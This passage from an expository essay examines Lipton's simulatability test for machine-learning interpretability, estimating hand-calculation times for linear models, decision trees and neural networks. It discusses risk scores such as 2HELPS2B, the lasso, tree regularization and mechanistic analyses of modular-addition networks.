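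For the kinds of model that Lipton discusses, size also doesn't determine how much work it takes to compute a prediction. The estimates below assume that each multiplication, addition or comparison takes five seconds, which is plausible for someone using a calculator and writing down the results. They leave out the squeezing function and the final threshold.

A linear model with n non-zero features takes n multiplications and n additions, including the one for the constant, so a model with five features takes 10 operations. In a network with five inputs and three hidden units, each hidden unit takes 10 operations for its weighted sum and one comparison for the ReLU. The output takes three multiplications and three additions. The total is 36 arithmetic operations and three comparisons, or 39 operations.

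| Model | Size | Operations per prediction | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full binary tree of depth 10 | 2,047 nodes | 10 | 50 seconds |
| Linear model, 5 features | 6 parameters | 10 | 50 seconds |
| Neural network, 5 inputs and 3 hidden units | 22 parameters | 39 | about 3 minutes |
| Linear model, 10,000 features, 100 of them non-zero | 10,001 parameters | 200 | about 17 minutes |
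| Linear model, 10,000 features, all non-zero | 10,001 parameters | 20,000 | about 28 hours |

The tree takes no longer to run than the five-feature linear model, although it is hundreds of times larger. The neural network is about a hundredth the size of the tree but takes almost four times as many operations.

The last two rows describe the same model with different inputs. Suppose it is the spam filter with 10,000 word counts. An email with 100 distinct words has a count of zero for the other 9,900, and a person can skip them. The calculation takes 200 operations, plus the time to find 100 words in the list of weights. An input with no zeros would take a hundred times as long. The model is the same size in both cases, so the two subtypes, model size and calculation time, can vary separately in linear models as well as in trees.

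Work per prediction therefore depends on the input as well as the model. Slack and colleagues report the same for trees, where the count depends on the path a case takes. Someone who calls a model simulatable because it needs little work should say whether they mean for a typical input or the worst one. Otherwise, the same spam filter could pass the test on short emails and fail it on long ones. A model's size doesn't vary with the input, which may be one reason researchers more often report the number of nodes or features.

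The definition also refers to a single person. Before electronic computers, teams of human computers divided long calculations among themselves. A hundred people could finish the 20,000 operations in about 17 minutes, not counting the time to combine their subtotals. But none of them would have stepped through every calculation, so the model would still fail Lipton's test.

### Reasonable time

Without a time limit, every model would pass, because a computer program is a list of exact instructions that anyone with enough paper and time can follow. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person calculating by fixed rules. In 1952 he played a game of chess by following his own program, working out its moves by hand because the program was too complex for the computers of the time.

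A calculation can thus be possible in principle but far beyond what people can do. Ladha and colleagues quote the logician Paul Bernays, who observed in 1935 that a number such as 67 to the power of 257^729 no longer has any concrete meaning for human calculation. They argue that any useful definition of feasible computation must exclude some things that are computable, since the discussion would otherwise be trivial. A useful definition of simulatability must likewise exclude some models that a person could simulate only in principle, and Lipton's does so by requiring "reasonable time".

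Computer scientists often count a problem as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, a standard that goes back to Cobham and Edmonds. This standard is no help for testing simulatability, because a linear model takes 2n operations for n features and so meets it even with a billion features. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017), which studies what people can compute in their heads, rejects the standard as irrelevant to humans and uses concrete numbers of steps. For passwords, it allows a person up to an hour to memorize a secret key and less than a minute to work out the password for each website.

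Those limits suit passwords because people log in often. A reasonable time for running a model also depends on the purpose. A doctor in an emergency department may have a minute, while an expert witness in a court case could spend a week on one prediction. A weather forecast has to be finished before the weather it predicts, but when people first tried to calculate forecasts by hand, in the 1920s, the work took longer than the period it was supposed to predict. Experts in different fields disagree about feasibility for similar reasons. Ladha and colleagues mention property testing, a branch of computer science in which even reading the whole input counts as infeasible.

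No purpose gives an exact limit, however. Ladha and colleagues discuss an objection that the philosopher Michael Dummett raised against the idea of "feasible numbers". If a number n is feasible, it seems that n + 1 must be too, but then every number is feasible. Similarly, if a person can run a model with 200 operations in reasonable time, one more operation adds only five seconds, which can hardly make the time unreasonable. Repeating this step often enough would make the 28-hour calculation count as reasonable too. The argument shows that "reasonable" has no sharp boundary, but there can still be clear cases, just as some people are clearly tall even though no exact height makes someone tall.

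Lipton accepted that the word is subjective but thought that, because human cognition is so limited, "this ambiguity might only span several orders of magnitude". One can check this with the same five seconds per operation:

- One minute allows 12 operations.
- One hour allows 720.
- An eight-hour day allows 5,760.
- A 40-hour week allows 28,800.

A 40-hour work week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, a little over three orders of magnitude. If a fast person needs one second per operation and a slow one needs 20, the range grows to about 48,000, between four and five orders of magnitude. So if nobody considers a year of work reasonable, Lipton's estimate is about right.

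But the range is larger than "only" suggests. At five seconds per operation, a linear model can have up to 6 features with a one-minute limit and up to 14,400 with a one-week limit. The 46-feature models for pneumonia patients would take 92 operations, or nearly eight minutes, so they would fail in the emergency department and pass in the courtroom. The small neural network in the table also fails with a one-minute limit and passes with a one-hour limit. People may need longer than these estimates, since some participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment spent more than 30 minutes on a network of about this size.

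The range of times that could count as reasonable is narrow enough to settle extreme cases. At five seconds per operation, a person would need 158 years without sleep to work through a model that takes a billion operations, which is unreasonable for any plausible purpose or level of skill at arithmetic.

One can also compare two models without choosing a limit. If their operations are about equally hard, the model that needs more of them takes the same person longer. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because sufficiently big ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model can exceed the small network in both size and work. With 22 non-zero features, it has 23 parameters and takes 44 operations, while the network has 22 parameters and takes 39 operations.

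Whether a decision tree takes less work than the network depends on the tree's shape. The tree of depth 10 takes less work, though it is much bigger. To take more than the network's 39 operations, a tree would need a path of at least 40 questions, and a full tree of that depth would have over 2 trillion nodes. Only a lopsided tree could have such a long path and still be small enough to print. A rule list has this shape, because the person checks one rule after another until one applies. With 40 rules of one condition each, a case that reaches the last rule takes 40 comparisons, one more operation than the network.

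## When a linear model passes the test and when it fails

The usual argument that linear models are transparent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features.
2. The sum has few terms.
3. Each term means something.
4. Therefore, a person can compute the prediction and follow it.

The definition of a linear model requires only a weighted sum of features. The number of terms depends on how many weights are non-zero, and their meaning depends on the features, so someone has to check both for each model. The conclusion also combines two abilities, computing the prediction and following it. A person can compute a short sum without knowing what its terms mean, as with the five anonymous features V1 to V5, but they need the meanings to understand how each step relates to the patient or the loan.

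### A seizure score worked out by hand

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward signs. Hospitals detect them with continuous EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, often for a day or more. This takes a lot of staff time and equipment, so doctors want to know which patients are likely to have a seizure. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, trained a linear model to predict this risk on 5,427 recordings from three hospitals. They limited it to at most six features and whole-number weights between −10 and 10. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, assigns one or two points for each feature present.

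A hypothetical patient has a history of epilepsy. The EEG shows sharp waves that repeat about once a second on one side of the brain, with fast activity on top of them. It shows no isolated spikes or short seizure-like bursts.

| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges on one side or independently on both, or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
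| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of such a pattern | 1 | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizures | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

A second table converts the total into a risk of seizures. It also shows how many patients with each score actually had seizures, both in the original study and in a later study of 2,111 patients at six centres (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*).

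| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The patient's predicted risk is 50 percent. If the sharp waves had come more than twice a second, the total would have been 4 and the risk 73 percent.

The predicted risks match a logistic regression with a constant of −3:

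p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

The table saves the user from calculating this. The user also has nothing to multiply, because every feature is a yes/no question. The calculation is a few additions and one look-up, which take about half a minute at five seconds each. All three premises hold, at least for a neurologist, who knows what the findings mean.

The sum is short partly because a person has already done the hard work of reading the EEG and recognizing the patterns. Struck and colleagues required the people who entered the data to pass an examination on these patterns. Lipton's test starts from the model's input, so it doesn't count the work of reading the EEG.

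The limits on the model slightly reduced its accuracy. A logistic regression with no limit on features and no rounding used 21 variables and had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for the score. In the 2020 study, the score's AUC was 0.804. Researchers are still testing the score in new settings. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine recordings.

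### How training produces a short sum

Ordinary training gives almost every feature a non-zero weight, because a small weight on even an irrelevant feature usually improves the model's fit to the training data slightly. To get a sparse model, someone has to pick the features or change what the training minimizes.

Experts picked them for CHADS₂, a well-known stroke score. A panel decided to give one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed a method that chooses both the features and the points from data. This method, RiskSLIM, produced 2HELPS2B. It minimizes

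(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

where sᵢ is the score of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is small when the predicted risks fit the outcomes. C₀ is the price of a feature, so the method includes a feature only if it improves the fit by more than that. The user can also set an explicit limit, such as six features, and restrict the weights to small whole numbers.

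This makes training much harder. With 24 candidate features, there are 134,596 ways to choose six. Each of the six can have any of 20 non-zero weights between −10 and 10, which makes more than 8 trillion possible models, not counting the constant. The algorithm splits the possibilities into regions and discards any region that it can prove doesn't contain the best model, so it doesn't have to try every model. In the worst case this can still take too long, but Ustun and Rudin solved many real problems in minutes.

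A completed search proves that no other score within the same limits fits the training data better. If the score still predicts badly on the training data, the developer knows that the limits were too strict, because the search can't have missed a better score. This proof is a form of algorithmic transparency, even though whole-number weights have no smooth, bowl-shaped error surface.

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is a simpler way to get sparsity. It adds a penalty for the size of the weights, so that training minimizes

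training error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

A model with one feature shows why this produces weights of exactly zero. Its squared error is Aβ² − 2Bβ + C, which is lowest at β = B/A. Suppose B is positive. Raising β from zero to a tiny value ε reduces the error by about 2Bε but adds λε to the penalty. If 2B is less than λ, the sum of error and penalty goes up, so the best weight is zero. Otherwise the best weight is (B − λ/2)/A.

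With A = 1 and λ = 1, the weight of a useful feature with B = 2 falls from 2 to 1.5, and the weight of a weak one with B = 0.3 falls from 0.3 to 0. With a penalty on the square of the weight, λβ², the weak feature's best weight would be B/(A + λ), or 0.15, so the feature would stay in the model.

Users of the lasso can't set the number of features directly. They have to raise λ until enough features drop out, which also shrinks the remaining weights. Those weights aren't whole numbers, and rounding them can distort the risks. Struck and colleagues tried a logistic regression that combined the lasso penalty with a squared one, under the same limits as their score. It ranked patients as well as the score did, with an AUC of 0.821, but its average calibration error (the gap between predicted and observed risks) was 8.9 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the score.

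### Too many terms, or terms without meaning

No penalty can produce a model that is both short and accurate if the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of features. In the spam filter with 10,000 word counts, a high λ would leave a short list of words, and the filter would miss spam that uses other words, while a low λ would let it catch more spam but leave a list too long to work through.

More inputs also mean more chances to enter one incorrectly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending and needs more than 130 inputs. If each entry has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 6 percent of forms with six entries.

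A short sum can still fail if its features are anonymous or heavily engineered. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, argue that even plain names may not be enough. In their example, a model diagnoses cancer if

0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape measure) + 0.5 × (percentage growth) > 10

Anyone can calculate this, but it is unclear what the sum of an area, a shape measure and a percentage represents. They doubt that a patient would agree to surgery based on such a model, even if it had been completely accurate on past data.

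The objection is weaker for logistic regression, where all the terms share a unit because each adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds. In 2HELPS2B, every point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7, whether it comes from the EEG or from the patient's history. The total therefore has a statistical meaning, though not a physical one.

### Correlated features

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give a small example in which every term has a plain name and one of them still misleads. The model estimates a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. With both features rescaled to the same spread, it is

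age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Heavier children are usually older, and if weight were the only feature, its coefficient would be 2.12 × 0.9 − 0.94 = +0.97. In the full model, the coefficient is negative because it describes the effect of weight among children of the same height, like the coefficient on rooms in the house-price model. The model passes the simulatability test easily, but someone who reads the weight term by itself will wrongly conclude that heavier children are usually younger.

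Bertsimas and colleagues suggest checking a model's accuracy after each term a person reads, because counting terms doesn't capture this problem. With no terms, the mean squared error is 2.04. A reader who starts with height gets an error of 1.13, while one who starts with weight gets 4.74, which is worse than having no terms at all. Both reach 0.25 after the second term.

Sparsity doesn't necessarily help. When two features are closely correlated, a sparsity penalty may remove one of them, and Huber and colleagues warn that it could remove the cause and keep a feature that merely correlates with it. The resulting model is shorter and looks clearer, but it shows less accurately what drives the outcome.

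### A straight line for a curved relation

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found that a linear model may also use features unrelated to the outcome. They took the records of 14,407 people from an American health survey, with 79 features each, and replaced the real outcomes with simulated risks of death that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI). The effect of age on the log-odds was always linear. The effect of BMI changed over eleven versions of the data from a straight line to a U, with higher risk for both very thin and very heavy people.

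On each version, Lundberg and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty and a set of gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of as many as 1,000 decision trees. As the BMI curve bent, the logistic regression put more weight on the irrelevant features. A straight line can't represent a U, but some of the other features were related to age and BMI in curved ways, so a weighted sum of them could approximate part of the U and make the predictions slightly more accurate. The lasso penalty didn't prevent this shift in weight, probably because they had tuned it for accuracy. The boosted trees relied on age and BMI in every version.

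Linear models are easier to simulate than tree-based ones, although Lundberg and colleagues conclude that tree-based models can be more interpretable. Nobody could step through 1,000 trees in reasonable time, while even a logistic regression with all 79 features takes only 158 operations. But the experiment shows that a person can calculate every term of a linear model and still draw the wrong conclusion about what affects the risk of death. Adding BMI² as a feature would fix this and keep the model small, because the simulated risk is exactly a linear model with that extra feature. The additive models of Lou and colleagues could also represent the risk with one line and one curve.

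### No type of model passes automatically

The premises show why Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A model's type determines how it combines its inputs, whether by adding them, checking rules in order or following branches, but not how many inputs it has or what they mean. A list of 5,000 rules fails the test for the same reason as the spam filter, and a decision tree that branches only on V1 to V5 is no easier to follow than the linear model with anonymous inputs.

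Developers may also face what Lipton describes as a trade-off between two kinds of transparency, algorithmic transparency and decomposability. A neural network can use inputs with plain meanings, but its training isn't guaranteed to reach a unique solution. A linear model has that guarantee, but if it needs engineered features to match the network's performance, its inputs lose their plain meaning.

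The essay's only evidence for this is the study of clinical records with Kale and Wetzel. The network's advantage is also smaller than the word "decomposability" suggests, because Lipton's definition requires inputs, parameters and calculations all to have intuitive meanings, and a network's hidden units often have none. Feature engineering doesn't always destroy meaning, either. The findings in 2HELPS2B are far removed from the raw voltages of an EEG, but neurologists have names for all of them.

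### The accuracy of sparse models

The trade-off arises only if simple models with plain features are less accurate. Rudin disputes this for structured data. She criticizes a widely known diagram by the American research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises. The diagram has no units on its axes and isn't based on any data.

Rudin reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a model with three if-then rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and processing it again. The most accurate models they found were sparse. If this is typical, comparisons on fixed datasets underestimate interpretable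 models, because they leave out the improvements that people make after understanding a first version.

These examples come from Rudin's own field, and other results are less favourable. Lundberg and colleagues compared models on three medical datasets with between 79 and 2,185 features, and gradient-boosted trees significantly outperformed linear models on all three. The trees also outperformed neural networks, so greater complexity did not guarantee accuracy.

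The January 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues covers many more datasets. On 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, logistic regression performed about as well as most other methods. Only explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, had a slight advantage. On 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, linear models were among the least accurate. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best.

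The linear models seem to have lost accuracy because they could fit only straight-line relationships, not because they were short. The lasso used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. The formulas from symbolic regression also stayed small, yet their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the boosting machines in a direct comparison. When Billa and colleagues gave the lasso squares and products of the original features, its predictions improved, but the number of terms rose sharply. This is close to Lipton's trade-off, but within the family of linear models.

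All sixteen methods in that comparison count as interpretable, so it doesn't measure how far they fall short of random forests or neural networks. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Räz's defence of linear models and trees

The philosopher Tim Räz accepts many of Lipton's points but thinks that there are good reasons to call linear models and small trees highly interpretable. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, is concerned with what a trained model does across all possible inputs, rather than with how it came about or whether it describes the world correctly. Four properties make this easy to grasp for a linear model:

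- Its graph has a simple shape, which is a line for one feature, a plane for two and a hyperplane for more.
- Each weight directly gives the strength of a feature's effect on the output.
- Features don't interact, so a person can consider their contributions separately and add them up.
- The same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how the model behaves near one case therefore knows how it behaves for every case.

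The spam filter with 10,000 word counts has all four properties, so none of them requires a short sum. A person can know that one more occurrence of "free" always adds the same amount to an email's score, even though they couldn't work out a long email's score in reasonable time. Räz's interpretability therefore differs from simulatability. Räz describes simulatability as the ability to compute a model's output efficiently, which leaves out Lipton's requirement that a person be able to do the computation.

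The properties also hold less well for risk scores. In 2HELPS2B, one more point raises the risk by 7 percentage points for a patient with a score of 0, but by 23 for a patient with a score of 2. Each point adds the same amount to the log-odds but not to the risk. Räz discusses only models with numerical outcomes and leaves classification for later work.

People understand a decision tree differently, by starting at the top and seeing how its questions divide all possible cases into groups, each with its own prediction. They can't infer one group's prediction from another's. Räz looked for a mathematical property that makes both linear models and decision trees interpretable and found none. The only functions in both families are constant functions, which give every case the same prediction.

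Räz responds to Lipton's point about high-dimensional models by arguing that every type of model becomes harder to understand as it takes in more features. This makes interpretability a matter of degree, so a big linear model doesn't show that linear models as such are opaque. Räz agrees that fragile weights and engineered features are real problems, but says they concern understanding the world through a model rather than understanding the model.

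That distinction works well for the formula for a child's age. We can see how the formula's output changes with height and weight, and confusion arises only when someone treats the coefficients as facts about children. The distinction works less well for anonymous features. If we don't know what V3 measures, we can't say which real patients would get a different prediction, and being able to say so is part of knowing what the model does.

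Räz largely agrees with Lipton about trees. A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however complicated the pattern, so only small trees are interpretable.

From these cases and two more general kinds of model, Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to interpret: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single features, and more complex interactions between features. There is no fixed way to weigh them against each other. A small tree, for instance, can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to read, because each interaction is a series of yes/no questions. Deep neural networks usually do badly on all four.

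## Why neural networks fail the test, and which ones do not

Lipton's test doesn't mention neural networks. The usual argument that they fail it goes like this:

1. To simulate a model, a person must carry out every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.
2. Useful neural networks need far more calculations than a person can do in reasonable time.
3. Therefore, nobody can simulate a useful neural network.

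The first premise is just the definition. Only the second is about networks, and it concerns their size. Size can rule out a linear model too, and a network small enough to work through by hand passes the test.

### A network that passes

Suppose that a clinic runs two tests for the same disease. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The clinic wants to call the patient back when the tests disagree, which means that exactly one of the two is positive. A network with two hidden units can detect this:

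h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts the positive results, and h₂ detects when both are positive. The output is the count, minus 2 if both are positive.

A person who reuses the sum x₁ + x₂ and skips multiplications by 1 needs six operations, or half a minute at five seconds each. The network has only nine parameters, and most people could keep the whole procedure in mind after reading it once. The network is also decomposable, because both hidden units have a plain meaning.

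No linear model can detect a disagreement between the two tests from the same two inputs. Suppose one reported a disagreement whenever β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ was above some threshold t. The two cases with one positive test would require β₀ + β₁ > t and β₀ + β₂ > t, and adding these gives 2β₀ + β₁ + β₂ > 2t. The other two cases would require β₀ ≤ t and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ ≤ t, and adding these gives 2β₀ + β₁ + β₂ ≤ 2t, which contradicts the first sum. Minsky and Papert investigated in 1969 which functions particular networks could represent, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

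Networks for real data can also be small enough for a person to simulate. A network with the 46 pneumonia features and ten hidden units takes 950 operations, which an expert witness could work through in about 80 minutes, barring mistakes.

### The sum for a language model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the calculation. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a suitable example because anyone can download its weights. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists 61 layers and a trillion parameters. The model divides most of its parameters among groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. NVIDIA's *kimi k2.6* (2026) lists 384 experts and a release date of 29 April 2026. Both pages list 32 billion active parameters, about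 3 percent of the total.

Each active parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition:

32 billion × 2 = 64 billion operations

64 billion × 5 seconds = 320 billion seconds ≈ 10,000 years

This is the time for one token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about a million years. The estimate leaves out the nonlinear functions and the comparison of each token with earlier ones, so the real figure is higher. A person who needed only one second per operation would still take 2,000 years per token. Reading all the parameters once, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years.

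According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. It replaced Kimi K2.6 as the company's largest model.

The calculation shows that this model fails the test, but not that every useful model must fail it. An online essay, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, makes the stronger claim that a simulatable model can be at most as capable as a human, because otherwise a person couldn't follow its steps. One reader replied that training might discover a radically simple method that people could follow easily, even though they had been unable to invent it. The reply seems logically right, but the reader conceded that deep learning doesn't work this way.

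Lipton worried that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. If doctors accept only models they can follow, this may build trust now but delay better care. Lipton concluded that people should give up predictive power for transparency only when they have a good reason.

### Hidden units without names

People also call networks opaque because their hidden units have no names and interact in nonlinear ways. This separate argument concerns decomposability. The network for the two medical tests is nonlinear because a positive result on the first test raises the output by 1 if the second test is negative and lowers it by 1 if the second is positive. Anyone can still run it, and could run it just as quickly if its hidden units matched no medical concept.

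In large networks, the lack of names for neurons is a real problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons in ordinary language models activate in unpredictable patterns that don't correspond to concepts people understand. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with far fewer connections per neuron. Each neuron in the ordinary network would then do parts of several unrelated jobs, so no single name would fit it.

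Even if somebody correctly labeled every active parameter of Kimi K2.6, a person would still need 10,000 years to calculate a token. Shrinking a network, meanwhile, doesn't label its hidden units. Attempts to make networks more transparent often make progress on either size or labeling, but not both.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, started from Lipton's definition of simulatability and looked for a way to train networks towards it. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the training objective, as the lasso does. Training minimizes

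training error + λ × Ω(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute Ω(W), one takes the network as it currently is and does the following:

1. Run it on the training cases and record its yes/no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions (not to the true outcomes) and prune it.
3. Count the questions each case passes through in the tree, and take the average.

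If the tree needs six questions for an average case, the penalty is 6λ. Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of nodes because path length counts the steps a person would take. Counting nodes might also penalize a tree that handles most cases quickly but needs many extra questions for a few outliers.

Training improves the weights in small steps, which requires calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty. Fitting a tree doesn't provide this information, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to estimate Ω(W) from the weights, and used its estimate instead. Training took less than twice as long as with an ordinary penalty.

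They tested the method on speech recordings and on the medical records of 53,236 people with HIV and 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. For the sepsis patients, a recurrent network used 35 vital signs and laboratory results from each hour to predict five outcomes, such as death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. When the matching trees had short paths of two to ten questions, the networks with the tree penalty had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with penalties on the size of the weights. They also did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

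Wu and colleagues report that the tree typically agreed with the network on 85 to 90 percent of test cases. Agreement ranged from 81 percent, for in-hospital deaths of sepsis patients, to 93 percent. They consider the trees small enough to simulate by hand, with path lengths of 25 or less, so a typical prediction would take about two minutes at most.

A person can run only an approximation of the sepsis network by hand. With 50 hidden units, the network uses about 13,000 weights for every hour of data. For an average record of 15 hours, this makes 390,000 operations, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* also concludes that, strictly speaking, these networks are not simulatable.

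The agreement figures need some care, too. If a network predicted survival for 90 percent of patients, a "tree" that predicted survival for everybody would already agree with it 90 percent of the time. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two follow the same steps. For the two medical tests, a different network,

output = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

gives the same four answers as before. But one of its hidden units detects that only the first test is positive and the other that only the second is, and neither counts anything.

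One reader of the essay asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is interpretable. If the extracted tree predicts almost as well, a hospital could use the tree alone and have a simulatable model. If the network is more accurate than the tree, the whole difference must come from cases where they disagree, and the tree can't explain the network's answers in those cases.

An approximate tree can still be informative. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree for ventilation used measures of breathing quality. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about missing variables, much as the asthma rule had exposed a problem in the pneumonia data. But the tree agreed least with the network on this outcome, so the odd pattern might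 have come partly from the tree.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) addresses networks that a single decision tree approximates poorly. It uses several trees, one for each group of cases that people defined beforehand. This can make the approximation closer, but not exact.

### Recovering the network's own procedure

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the trained network itself does. One of its best-known cases is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually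 got almost all the others right.

Although the task is simple, nobody could run this network in reasonable time. It has 512 hidden units and about 227,000 parameters, and a prediction takes roughly 550,000 operations, or a month without sleep. Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and found that it treats addition as rotation around a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The procedure has four steps:

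1. The first layer converts the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the cosines and chooses the c with the highest total.

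When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the five frequencies count equally, the total for 50 + 80 is 5 at c = 17 and about −2 at c = 18. One frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as high as 17, but over all five frequencies it scores only 1.4.

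Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 percent of the variance. Replacing those units with their formulas increased the network's error measure by only 3 percent and left its accuracy unchanged. The predictions got much worse when Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five frequencies from the output, but improved when they deleted everything else. The deletions are stronger evidence than agreement between a tree and a network, because they show which parts of the calculation the predictions depend on.

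By hand, the recovered procedure takes about 2,300 operations plus looking up the sines and cosines, or a little over three hours. So a person can run a close approximation of the network in an afternoon, though not the network itself. (They could also add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, which takes ten seconds and almost always matches the network's output, but involves none of its steps.)

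They could also do this without the weights. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* calls a model "theory simulatable" if a person can study it for a few hours and then run it by hand using only blank paper. The rotation procedure meets this standard for anyone who knows trigonometry and remembers five frequencies. Lipton's test is easier in this respect because the person can keep the parameters in front of them.

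The 2023 account had a gap. It described what enters and leaves the layer of hidden units, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related type of network, trained on a clock with 59 hours. In these networks, the hidden layer has to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that each hidden unit in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

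∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and k is the frequency, already converted to an angle. One short formula thus replaces a sum over many hidden units. Yip and colleagues could also calculate a limit on the error of this approximation from the weights, without trying every pair of inputs. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks. More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has traced how two-layer networks come to learn such a procedure during training, so this tiny task now has an account of both training and inference.

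The method worked partly because the task has a neat mathematical structure that researchers could recognize. It also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models solve much harder problems using more and larger circuits (parts of a network that together carry out a task).

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

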